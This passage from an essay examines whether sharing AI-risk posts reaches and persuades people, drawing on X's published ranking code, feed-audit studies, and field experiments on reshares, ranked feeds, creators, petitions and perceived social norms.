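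Someone who wants to know whether her posts will reach people new to AI risk should probably consider where she knows her contacts from before considering how they vote. A nurse with a few hundred Facebook friends from her home town may reach far more people who are new to the subject than an AI policy researcher with ten times as many followers.

### How ranking software chooses posts

Having the right friends doesn't guarantee that they see the post. X publishes much of the code behind For You, its default feed, so its ranking is easier to examine than that of other large platforms. As X (2026) describes the system in the notes to its May release, it assembles a feed in five steps:

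1. It gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others are *out-of-network content*, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find these, the software converts the user's history and every available post into lists of numbers and picks the posts that match the user best.
2. It removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, that come from blocked accounts or that contain words the user has muted. It also removes duplicate reposts of the same content.
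3. A model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, predicts how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, share it, click on it, block its author or report it.
4. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Actions such as liking have positive weights, and actions such as reporting have negative ones.
5. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of out-of-network posts, and picks the posts with the highest totals.

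A few thousand candidate posts compete for 35 places in the feed, according to JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author used AI to go through a later version of the code.

The matching in the first step limits what out-of-network content can do for a campaign. A post can reach strangers outside the sharer's own circle, but the matching selects those whose history suggests that they will engage with it. A person who has never lingered on anything about AI is a poor match for a post about AI risk, whoever wrote it.

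Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") that the weights became public on 13 August 2026. In JOPR's reading, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234. If two people follow each other, a reply to an original post can count for 20 instead of 5.

Suppose a woman writes her own post about AI risk, and the software is scoring it for her brother-in-law. They follow each other. The probabilities here are invented, and the real system uses about sixty predictions where this example has four:

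| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 4% | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 1% | 20 | 0.200 |
| Copy the link | 0.1% | 20 | 0.020 |
| Report | 0.01% | −234 | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.217 |

Nearly all of the score comes from the chance that he will reply. The formula treats replies that agree and replies that object the same way, so a relative who enjoys arguing with her may be more likely to see the post than one who silently approves. But if the subject irritated a relative enough to raise the predicted chance of a report from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the total would fall to 0.006 and the post would almost certainly lose its place. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, which is why JOPR rejects the popular claim that a single report cancels 468 likes.

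Suppose she reposts somebody else's thread instead, and the four probabilities stay the same. The bonus for mutual followers doesn't apply to reposts, so the weight on a reply drops to 5. Reposts from followed accounts also get the same discount as posts from strangers, which multiplies the score by 0.75. The total is 0.050, less than a quarter of her own post's score. A supporter who writes two sentences of her own therefore has a better chance of appearing in her friends' feeds than one who reposts, provided her friends find her sentences as interesting as the thread.

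Frequent posting can also lower a post's ranking. If several of one person's posts compete for places in the same feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, down to a floor of 25%. Facebook (2021) said it ranks posts partly because acquaintances who post frequently can bury posts from the people a user is closest to. Someone who shares an AI article every morning is only an acquaintance to most of her contacts, so this kind of ranking could push her posts down in their feeds.

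The repost filter in the second step is a problem for the norm claim, especially if belief in AI risk spreads by complex contagion. When five friends repost the same thread, the software removes the duplicates, so a viewer may see it only once. If each friend writes an original post instead, the viewer is more likely to see posts from all five, although a later step also thins out similar posts. Campaigns that supply a single graphic for everyone to post could face a stricter filter. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* describes an option in the code that would allow only one copy of an image into each feed, however many accounts had posted it. When he wrote, in late 2026, X had built the option but not switched it on.

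### Small accounts and links

X gives new posts from small accounts some help. In the August code, the software can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about fifteenth place in a user's feed. Mick, who reads each release of the code with Claude's help, says the later version sets the follower limit at 50,000. He adds that the boost lasts for two hours or 200 views, that early likes help decide which posts get it, and that only original posts qualify. He is one user interpreting a large and changing codebase, so the details are uncertain. If he is right, supporters who like a friend's new post soon after it appears may help it reach strangers, whereas reposting it sends it only to their own followers.

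The help is modest compared with the disadvantages small accounts face. JOPR found 26 extra checks, on things such as spam, that a post must pass before people who don't follow the author can see it. X also sells subscriptions, and subscribers reach more people. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) gives figures from Buffer, a company that sells scheduling software, which analysed 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts. The median post from a free account had under 100 views, compared with nearly 600 for X's Premium subscribers and over 1,550 for its top tier. The comparison exaggerates the effect of subscribing, because people who pay are likely to be more active and to have more followers to begin with. The figure for free accounts is still a useful guide to how many views to expect without a subscription.

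Links are the most disputed part of X's ranking. Musk acknowledged in 2024 that posts with links got less reach. In July 2026, he said that X had not penalised them for over a year. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, argued that both statements could be true and posts with links could still lose reach. The code released in January contained no rule against links, but it also didn't predict whether a user would open one, so a reader who left X to read an article would count the same as one who ignored the post. According to JOPR, the August code does make this prediction, which removes one cause of the problem. Mick found another possible cause, a 70% cut for out-of-network posts that get far more link clicks than usual, but this too was built and not switched on.

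Buffer's data don't establish whether X penalizes posts with links. Buffer's *Do Posts with Links Affect Content Performance on X?* found that links did worse than other formats even for Premium accounts. This is better evidence than the figure marketers often quote as proof of a penalty, that posts with links from free accounts have had a median engagement of zero since March 2025. The median for all posts from free accounts was also zero, so that figure doesn't show how much worse a link does than plain text. The article recommends putting the main message in the post itself and treating the link as a supplement. This is sensible for a sharer whether or not X penalizes links, since most people who see a link never open it.

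Campaigns that tell supporters to write "please share" may also be giving bad advice. X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. Mick reports that a labeled post gets no ranking credit for the predicted action, although he couldn't confirm that the last setting needed for this was turned on.

All these details go out of date quickly. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" tap went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in the release Mick described. After Twitter's first release of code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms change their weights frequently. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that a partial release can explain what X amplifies, because the role of the Grok model remains unclear. The weights are public, but they multiply predictions from a model trained on users' behaviour, and nobody can work out those predictions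 by reading the formula.

### Does ranking favour people who already agree?

Auditors compare what users could have seen with what the software showed them. In the 2015 Facebook study, ranking made stories from the opposing political side 8% less likely to appear than stories from the user's own side for liberals, and 5% less likely for conservatives. Among the stories that appeared, conservatives were 17% less likely to click on one from the opposing side than one from their own, and liberals were 6% less likely.

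Bakshy and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, concluded that individual choice limits exposure more than the algorithm does. Their figures support this for conservatives but not for liberals, for whom ranking had a slightly larger effect. Choice and ranking are also hard to separate, since the ranking depends on what people clicked on before. The researchers' other conclusion, that a person's mix of friends mattered more than either, is more secure.

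A much larger study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2023), reopened the question with aggregated data on 208 million American Facebook users during the 2020 election. It compared the political news that users could have seen, the news that appeared in their feeds, and the news they engaged with. Liberal and conservative audiences were highly separate, and the separation grew at each stage.

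Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2015 study, disputed the finding about ranking. Messing's letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), pointed out that the result depended on treating each website as a unit. A site such as YouTube has both liberal and conservative pages, and averaging them hides the difference. When the researchers analysed individual pages, segregation was higher throughout, but there was no meaningful difference overall between the news available and the news displayed. Messing went further in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, arguing that the 2020 data showed no meaningful filter bubble (a feed that software has cleared of opposing views).

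González-Bailón and her co-author David Lazer replied that the overall figure combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in what individual users and pages shared, and greatly reduced it in what people posted to groups. Messing had called the increase a trace, while they considered it substantial. The result for individual users is the one that applies to someone sharing an article with friends, and both sides agree that it was an increase. Ranking probably makes her audience somewhat more like-minded than her friends list, though the two sides still dispute by how much.

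The most recent audit of X's feed comes from an experiment on its political effects. The experiment's content analysis, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), found that the algorithm showed users more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. This finding concerns political posts in general, so it doesn't show how the algorithm treats an ordinary user's link to a newspaper article about AI.

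An invented example shows how the two filters combine. Suppose the woman from the earlier example has 400 Facebook friends, 100 who already worry about AI and 300 who don't. Ranking shows her post to 24% of the worried friends, because they have responded to such posts before, and to 12% of the others. Then 24 worried and 36 unworried friends see it. If ranking had shown the post to an equal share of each group and still reached 60 people, 45 of them would have been unworried.

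She also has 400 followers on X, where she mostly follows AI news, and 320 of them are already worried. With the same ranking, about 77 worried followers and 10 unworried ones see the post. It gets more views than on Facebook but reaches fewer than a third as many people who might change their minds. The example assumes that ranking makes a worried follower twice as likely to see the post as an unworried one. That is a much stronger preference than the 5% to 8% measured for party politics on Facebook, but the choice of network still matters more.

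### The same warning in four places

Suppose someone has read a good newspaper article about AI risk and wants to share it. If she posts the link on X, her audience will be mostly people like her, and the post may reach fewer people because it contains a link. Ranking also affects followers who avoid the For You feed. Partridge notes that since November 2025 X has sorted the Following feed by predicted engagement too, unless the user chooses chronological order. An original post has a small chance of reaching strangers, though most of them will have some interest in AI.

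A Facebook post to friends is less likely to spread, but its initial audience is better. Her friends also know her, which strengthens the claim about norms. She can't choose which of them see the post, and those who skip her posts about AI will probably see fewer of them over time.

If she turns the article into a short video, her friends will have little effect on who sees it. TikTok fills its main feed largely with videos from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and Partridge lists watch time and completion as the signals that count most there. TikTok doesn't publish its ranking code, so Partridge's list is an outsider's account. A video that holds people's attention could reach many who have never heard the argument, but most videos by beginners will reach few people. The video does little for the norm claim, since most viewers don't know her.

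A group chat shows messages to every member in order, without ranking them, and anyone who hasn't muted the chat is likely to see them. The sharer also picks the audience, so she can choose a group where the subject is new. If the woman sends the article to a chat of 12 relatives, 9 of whom have never worried about AI, it can reach about as many unworried people as her post to 400 followers on X. The relatives will also see each other's replies, including any that dismiss the article.

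## Experiments that changed what people's feeds contain

Someone who sees a friend's post about AI risk and later worries about AI might have worried anyway. To find out whether posts change minds, researchers run field experiments. They alter the real feeds of randomly chosen volunteers, leave other volunteers' feeds alone, and survey both groups afterwards. The main experiments of this kind concern party politics, not AI.

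Papers on these experiments often report effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.1 s.d. would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 54th.

### Facebook without reshares

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Their study was one of several experiments that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran with outside academics. Facebook showed invitations to 14.6 million adults, and 1.3% agreed to take part (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). R Street, an American think tank, puts the number of full respondents at 7,730 in *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, though that may count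 only one of the groups.

Reshares make up more than a quarter of the posts that Facebook users see, according to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a summary of the study by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. Participants whose feeds had no reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. Posts from friends fell by 10 percentage points as a share of their feeds, and posts from groups and pages replaced them.

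Participants who saw no reshares also knew less about the news. The drop was clear among the volunteers, who used Facebook much more than most people do, but the researchers could not distinguish it from zero after weighting the results to represent Facebook users in general. They found no significant change in political polarization or in any political attitude they measured. Participants also did not change their view of how polarized the country was, the outcome closest to the norm claim.

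This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change minds by forwarding articles, but removing every reshare is a very different test from adding one. In another of the Meta experiments, people with ordinary feeds saw an average of 267 posts a day. If a quarter of those were reshares, each participant in the reshares experiment missed about 67 a day, or about 6,000 over the three months. Most of these would have had nothing to do with politics, let alone AI.

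Reshares also argue for opposing views. Someone who misses 50 posts in favour of a candidate and 50 against might end up with the same opinion, even if each post would have had some effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants ordinarily saw more than twice as much from like-minded sources as from opposing ones. If reshares were very persuasive, removing them should have made people's views less one-sided. Still, the result is better evidence about the mixture of posts that people forward than about a set of posts that all make the same case.

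Participants in the treatment group could also still see a common kind of share, in which a friend wrote her own post and attached a link.

### More mixed feeds, unranked feeds and no Facebook

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether 23,377 participants' views would change if they saw less from their own side. For three months, Facebook lowered the ranking of content from friends, groups and pages that shared a treated participant's political leaning. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

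Posts from the opposing side filled only part of the gap, rising from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, while posts from sources with no clear leaning rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. Participants compensated to some extent by becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to each post from the other side.

The researchers detected no effect on any of the eight main attitude measures, which included ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with little political knowledge, and none of 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests.

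However, the change in people's feeds was smaller than it looks in percentage terms. Treated participants saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, or roughly 4,600 over the period. Only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user sees is political, so at that rate about 300 of the missing posts concerned politics, and participants gained only about 100 political posts from the other side. That is still about a hundred times what one person adds to a feed by sharing a single post, but it amounts to about one extra opposing post a day during a presidential election.

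The other Meta experiments produced similar results:

- **Chronological feeds.** Researchers replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Iyer reports no significant change in polarization, knowledge or political participation over three months.
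- **No political adverts.** *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes removing political adverts for six weeks from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The researchers detected no effect on knowledge, opinions of the candidates, donations or turnout. Campaigns had aimed most presidential adverts at their own supporters, so many of the missing adverts would have reached people who already agreed.
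- **No Facebook at all.** Researchers paid some of a group of 19,857 users $150 to stay off Facebook for the six weeks before the election. Their knowledge of the news fell by about 0.1 s.d., but they became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones. Polarization fell by 0.03 s.d., which was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

Meta shaped the research questions and the design of these studies. Michael Wagner, the academic the project asked to assess the collaboration, thought this reduced the researchers' independence but still called the studies rigorous. Facebook was also taking emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so even the control group's feeds were not quite normal.

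The deactivation experiment is the most useful of these for judging a single share. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks misses all the posts, articles and comments they would have seen there. If losing all of that barely changes political attitudes, one extra post is unlikely to change them much. But participants had already spent years on Facebook, and a break can't undo what they learned there.

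### Switching ranking on and off at X

In 2023, X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked independently of X and paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on one feed or the other, assigned at random. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and a quarter the chronological one, so some people switched ranking on for the experiment and others switched it off.

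The political effects came entirely from those who switched it on. These results rest on the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed. Compared with those who stayed on it, people who moved to the ranked feed were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
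- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine.

All three changes fit the ranked feed's tilt towards conservative posts. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points for the first result and 0.8 to 10.2 points for the second.

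Among the roughly 3,800 people who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off had no detectable effect. Scores on the same index differed by 0.017 s.d. between people whose ranked feed was switched off and those who kept it on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Those who switched ranking on were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns ranking off after years of using it still follows the accounts it led her to, so she still sees the posts she cares about most. This could also explain why Facebook's chronological feed had no effect on attitudes.

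Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently to a change of feed. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't alter the results, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. The evidence on followed accounts is also limited to the 2,387 participants who agreed to share their X names, and only about 550 of them had started on the chronological feed.

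Views on policy priorities and recent events changed, but neither group changed in party loyalty or *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. This is the most encouraging detail for AI risk, because opinions on AI are probably closer to the kind that changed. Many people have supported a party for decades, whereas few have held a view about superintelligence for more than a few years. For the same reason, the next post could change their opinions back.

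However, the shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, who were already more open to conservative messages, while Democrats hardly moved. If AI risk posts work the same way, they will mostly persuade people who are already somewhat inclined to worry. Posts in the ranked feed also averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. Ordinary people's posts rarely get nearly that many, so the experiment mostly tested exposure to popular accounts.

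The follow mechanism suggests that a share could aim to get a friend to follow a good writer on AI, since the friend would then see that writer's posts for months rather than read a single article. Nobody has tested whether a recommendation from a friend has this effect.

### Adding posts instead of removing them

Other researchers have changed people's feeds without the platforms' help, using browser software that rearranges posts as they load. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Moving those posts down narrowed the gap in people's feelings towards the two parties by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree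 scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five changes at once on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over up to six months. On average, the changes narrowed the same gap by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has typically widened every two and a half years in recent decades. The study's broader index of polarization fell by 0.027 s.d.

One of the five changes is especially relevant because it added new articles to people's feeds. The software inserted posts from 95 credible news organisations with a range of political leanings, matched them to each person's interests, and let them fill up to 15% of the feed. That is much more journalism than any friend could supply. Polarization in this group fell by 0.044 standard deviations, but the participants did not become measurably better informed about the news. They also reported slightly worse experiences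 on social media. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that negative news may have upset people or that the new posts displaced ones they valued.

Removing reshares lowered news knowledge among the Facebook volunteers, but adding news did not raise it among Stray and colleagues' participants. One possible reason is that the software worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. Another is that anyone who wanted to follow the 2024 election could hardly avoid hearing about it, so an extra headline added little to what they knew. Developments in AI safety get less coverage than a presidential race, so an article about them may be more likely to contain something the reader didn't know.

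Knowledge that doesn't change anyone's attitude could still be worth having if it makes a later argument easier to understand. Someone who already knows that researchers have resigned from AI companies over safety has some context when a candidate proposes a law. But the knowledge that Facebook users lost was mainly awareness of recent events, not the kind of understanding Karnofsky hopes to spread.

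### A tweet, a direct message and a friend's tweet

In *When Treatments are Tweets* (2015), Coppock, Guess and Ternovski studied something much closer to what a campaign's supporters do. They worked with the League of Conservation Voters, an American environmental group, on two 2014 petitions, one opposing tax breaks for oil companies and the other supporting limits on carbon emissions from power plants.

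For each petition, the group posted one public tweet with a link, then sent a private message with a similar request to a random selection of its followers. The researchers randomly chose some of the people who signed and showed them a button that encouraged them to tweet the petition. They could then compare followers who knew someone shown the button with followers who knew someone not shown it, so similarity between friends could not explain a difference.

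| | First petition | Second petition |
|---|---|---|
| Signed after the public tweet alone | 0 of 3,687 | 0 of 3,495 |
| Signed after a private message as well | 109 of 3,000 (3.6%) | 221 of 5,012 (4.4%) |
| Extra signing among people who followed a signer with the button | 0.5 points (not significant) | 2.0 points |

None of the 3,687 followers who were sent only the public tweet signed either petition. Some probably never saw it, and a single tweet is a weak test. Coppock and colleagues point out that if one follower in 10,000 would respond to a tweet, a sample of this size would often contain no responses. Still, the result makes a true response rate above about one in 1,200 unlikely.

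Private messages did far better, at about one signature for every 25 messages. Twitter also emailed most recipients about them, which made them hard to miss. The result supports the playbook *Mode 6*, which ranks a direct message above a public post, although these messages came from an organisation that the recipients had chosen to follow. A friend might do better because she knows the recipient, or worse because the recipient never asked to hear about the subject.

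The results for friends' tweets are mixed. In the second experiment, following a signer who had the button raised the chance of signing by 2 percentage points, from a base of about 1%. Among people whose contact tweeted only because of the button, the estimated increase was 5.6 points, larger than the effect of a private message from the organisation. The first experiment found no significant effect. A simple average of the two results is about 1.25 points, but the petitions differed, and the researchers urged caution because the finding did not replicate. A later note, *Errata On Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2016)*, confirms that all the estimates can be reproduced from the original data.

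Everyone in these experiments already followed an environmental group, so they had to be moved to act rather than persuaded that the environment matters. The group's followers had more than seven million followers of their own, but everyone who signed the petitions already followed the group. Only about 60 people tweeted each link, so most of the seven million had no chance to see it. Even so, homophily and short cascades would lead one to expect this result. A supporter who posts an AI petition may well collect signatures, but most are likely to come from people who were already worried.

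The private messages also varied in one word, calling people either "followers" or "organizers". The two versions produced about the same number of signatures, but in the first experiment "organizers" were less likely to tweet the link. The researchers suggest that the grander title may have seemed insincere or reminded people that organising is hard work.

### Following trusted creators for five months

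Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested the effect of repeatedly seeing the same creators. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and encouraged most of them to follow five creators from August to December 2024. One group's creators were progressives who mainly discussed politics. A second group's were progressives who mostly made videos about other things, such as food, fashion or humour, and occasionally covered a policy issue. A third group's almost never mentioned politics.

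Recommending the creators only modestly changed what people watched, so the researchers paid some participants $20 for answering a quiz correctly every two weeks. They asked only about the creators' non-political content, to avoid rewarding people for learning political facts. The main results come from these participants, who watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator, or 55 to 75 in total.

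Around election day, people who followed either kind of progressive creator held more liberal policy views than those who followed non-political creators, by about 0.1 standard deviations. This was partly because the non-political group became more conservative. The researchers think the quizzes led that group to use social media more at a time when right-leaning content was doing well there. By January the differences in opinion had faded somewhat, but when participants chose causes to donate to, those who had followed progressive creators still favoured liberal causes by about 10 percentage points more than the control group did.

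The mostly apolitical creators changed opinions about as much as the political ones, with far fewer political videos. Viewers also rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and people who felt most connected to their creators changed their opinions the most. Some participants received summaries of similar messages by email and text, which generally had smaller effects. That may be because they had no comparable relationship with the sender, or because reading a text takes much less time than watching dozens of videos.

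An ordinary person on social media has more in common with these creators than with a campaign account. Her friends follow her for posts about her children and garden, and for her jokes, and she might post about AI risk once a month. If the result carries over, her other posts help make the one about AI risk persuasive, and she would lose that advantage by posting about nothing else. This fits Karnofsky's preference for repeated contact over viral memes. But the result may not carry over, because these creators were skilled at holding attention and the researchers paid people to keep watching.

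Although opinions changed, Chmel and colleagues found no effect on voter registration, turnout, protest or other political activities. Turnout in 2024 was very high, which left less room for an increase. MIRI's case for spreading awareness depends on constituents making demands of their leaders, which requires more than agreeing with a video.

### Effects too small to detect

An experiment that finds nothing may have missed something small. As a rule of thumb, two equal groups need about this many people each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level of significance:

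people per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600 people per group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 160,000. Researchers need fewer people if they also know each person's earlier answers, as Nyhan and colleagues did, but an effect ten times smaller still requires a hundred times as many.

The creator experiment gives a very rough idea of what one post might do. Watching about 65 videos moved opinions by about 0.1 s.d., or about 0.0015 s.d. per video if each contributed equally. By the formula, detecting an effect that small would take 7 million people per group. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020. If it invited all of them to an experiment and 1.3% agreed, as before, it would have about 3 million participants, too few to detect such a small effect on opinions.

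A weak effect still adds up if enough people post. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, 0.0015 s.d. is a shift of about one person in 1,300. In the earlier Facebook example, 36 friends who weren't worried about AI saw the woman's post. If all 36 watched the attached video, she would change one mind for every 37 such posts, or one for every 370 if only a tenth of them watched. A thousand supporters who each posted once would change between 3 and 27 minds.

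Assuming that each video contributes equally could understate or overstate the effect of a single video. The first video a person sees about an unfamiliar danger might have much more effect than the sixty-fifth about a familiar election. But the sixty-fifth may work only because the viewer has spent five months getting to know its creator.

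## Experiments on visible support and perceived norms

The norm claim is true only if a sharer's friends revise their estimate of how many people worry about AI and the new estimate changes what they think or do. Few experiments cover both steps. In experiments that measure perceived norms, researchers tend to tell people about a survey or a court ruling. The large Facebook experiments involved real friends, but they measured what people did, not what people thought others believed.

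### From what people see to what they think others believe

People judge what a group thinks from little evidence. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) ran six experiments on this in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*. According to Scientific American, participants read records of a focus group and then estimated how the group and the general population felt about the issue. They rated an opinion as popular if it had come up several times, even if only one person had voiced it.

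According to Science Update's *Opinion Repetition* (2007), hearing one person repeat an opinion was almost as influential as hearing it from several people, even when participants knew that a single speaker was repeating himself. Weaver's explanation is that repetition makes an opinion familiar, and people assume familiar opinions are common.

The effect was strongest in participants who knew nothing about the group's preferences beforehand. Many people probably know as little about their acquaintances' views on AI risk, since they have never heard most of them mention it. But the speakers were strangers in a focus group, and a viewer who has known the sharer for years may judge his post in light of causes he was enthusiastic about before.

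Institutions can also shift perceived norms. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed the same 1,063 people five times, from March until four weeks after the US Supreme Court ruled for same-sex marriage in June 2015. After the ruling, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage than they had thought before. Their own opinions did not change, as the researchers explain in *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* (Behavioral Scientist).

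The survey had no comparison group, because everyone in the country could hear about the ruling. Tankard and Paluck also ran a controlled experiment with more than 1,600 people before the decision, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read an article predicting that the Court would probably rule in favour, and others read a version with a different forecast. The favourable forecast shifted both perceived norms and personal attitudes, whereas the survey found a shift only in perceived norms.

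Attitudes may also take longer than four weeks to change. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes research that linked legalisation to falling bias against gay people, with a sharper fall in states that had passed their own laws. The research did not measure opinions on marriage, and attitudes in states that acted early may have been changing anyway.

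If a Supreme Court ruling can leave people's own opinions unchanged, a friend's post, which has much less authority, might easily do the same. A viewer might conclude from the post that more people worry about AI than she had thought, but remain unworried herself.

Since June 2024, X has let only a post's author see who liked it, according to *When “Likers” Go Private* (2026). A supporter who likes a friend's warning about AI may encourage the friend, but her own followers can't see the like. To show them that she is worried, she has to post, repost or reply.

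### Correcting people's estimates of climate norms

The clearest evidence on the second step, from perceived norms to behaviour, comes from climate change. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 8,000 American adults in the spring of 2021. Of the first 2,000, 79% said that people in the United States should try to fight global warming, but their average guess was that 61% would say so. 62% said they tried to fight it themselves, and the average guess was 51%. Respondents could earn a small bonus for an accurate guess. *The role of social norms in the fight against climate change* (Falk, Fallak and Stötzer, 2022) reports that Germans make the same mistake.

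Andre and colleagues then ran an experiment with the other 6,000 people. One randomly chosen group learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, a second group learned that 79% think people should, and a control group learned neither figure. Everyone then decided how to split $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions. The researchers carried out 25 of these decisions, chosen at random, with real money.

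| | Told that 62% try | Told that 79% think people should |
|---|---|---|
| Change in donation (control group: $249) | +$12 | +$16 |
| Change in support for climate policies | +0.09 s.d. | +0.07 s.d. |
| Change in willingness to engage in activism | +0.04 s.d. (not significant) | +0.01 s.d. (not significant) |

The effects on policy support are close to the 0.1 standard deviations that other researchers found when they paid people to follow political creators for months, though respondents here saw only one number and a chart. But Andre and colleagues measured the effects within the same survey and acknowledge that the effect of a single message may fade.

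The result for activism is less encouraging. The index covered actions such as volunteering, protesting and contacting officials, which MIRI and PauseAI hope a worried public will take. Andre and colleagues suggest that activism is harder to shift because it is more demanding. They also cite research suggesting that people sometimes feel less need to protest once they learn how many others are on their side. There may also have been little misperception to correct, since political engagement was one of the few behaviours whose frequency Americans had estimated accurately.

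People who doubted the threat of climate change responded most. The 62% figure raised donations by $39 among those who did not believe that humans cause climate change, but did not significantly change donations among believers. This is surprising if perceived norms matter mainly because they keep concerned people quiet, since believers should then have responded most. The researchers suggest that sceptics may have been startled to learn that they were in a minority. The analysis was exploratory, but it offers some hope to people who share AI risk content with unconvinced friends.

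These effects may not fully carry over to a shared post. Participants saw a figure from a survey of 2,000 people and had to stay on the final screen for at least five seconds, whereas a friend's post is evidence about one person and most people scroll past it. The figures also raised donations mainly among people who had guessed too low. Among those whose guesses were already accurate or too high, donations rose by only about $5, which was not a significant change. The effect of a similar correction about AI would therefore depend on whether people underestimate how many others worry, which the climate results don't measure.

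Sharing a credible opinion poll instead of another warning would be one way to get closer to the experiment. The poll would show public opinion, and the friend's name would show that at least one person the viewer knows takes it seriously. The poll would have to show more concern than viewers expected, though, because one that showed less would correct their estimates downward.

### Friends' faces and voter turnout

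On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message at the top of their feeds encouraging them to vote. The message included a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. About 611,000 people saw the same message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records for *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, so they did not have to rely on users' own reports of whether they voted.

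The message with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, or about one extra voter for every 256 people. Without the faces, it had no measurable effect. Both versions included the counter, which showed that millions of people had voted, so the faces seem to have affected turnout more than the counter did. However, the group that saw no faces was fairly small for detecting effects of this size, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect of the counter.

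Bond and colleagues also looked at the friends of people who had seen the message. They counted friends as close if they interacted often enough on Facebook, which was true of 7% of friendships. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a person was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Other friends had no detectable effect on turnout, although they made people very slightly more likely to click the "I Voted" button.

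*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. An additional appeal to vote usually has less effect in presidential elections because people already hear so many.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Users matched to voting records | 6.3 million | 15.1 million |
| Direct effect on turnout | +0.39 points | +0.24 points |
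| Effect per close friend who received the message | +0.22 points | +0.10 points |
| Estimated extra voters, directly | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated extra voters, through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

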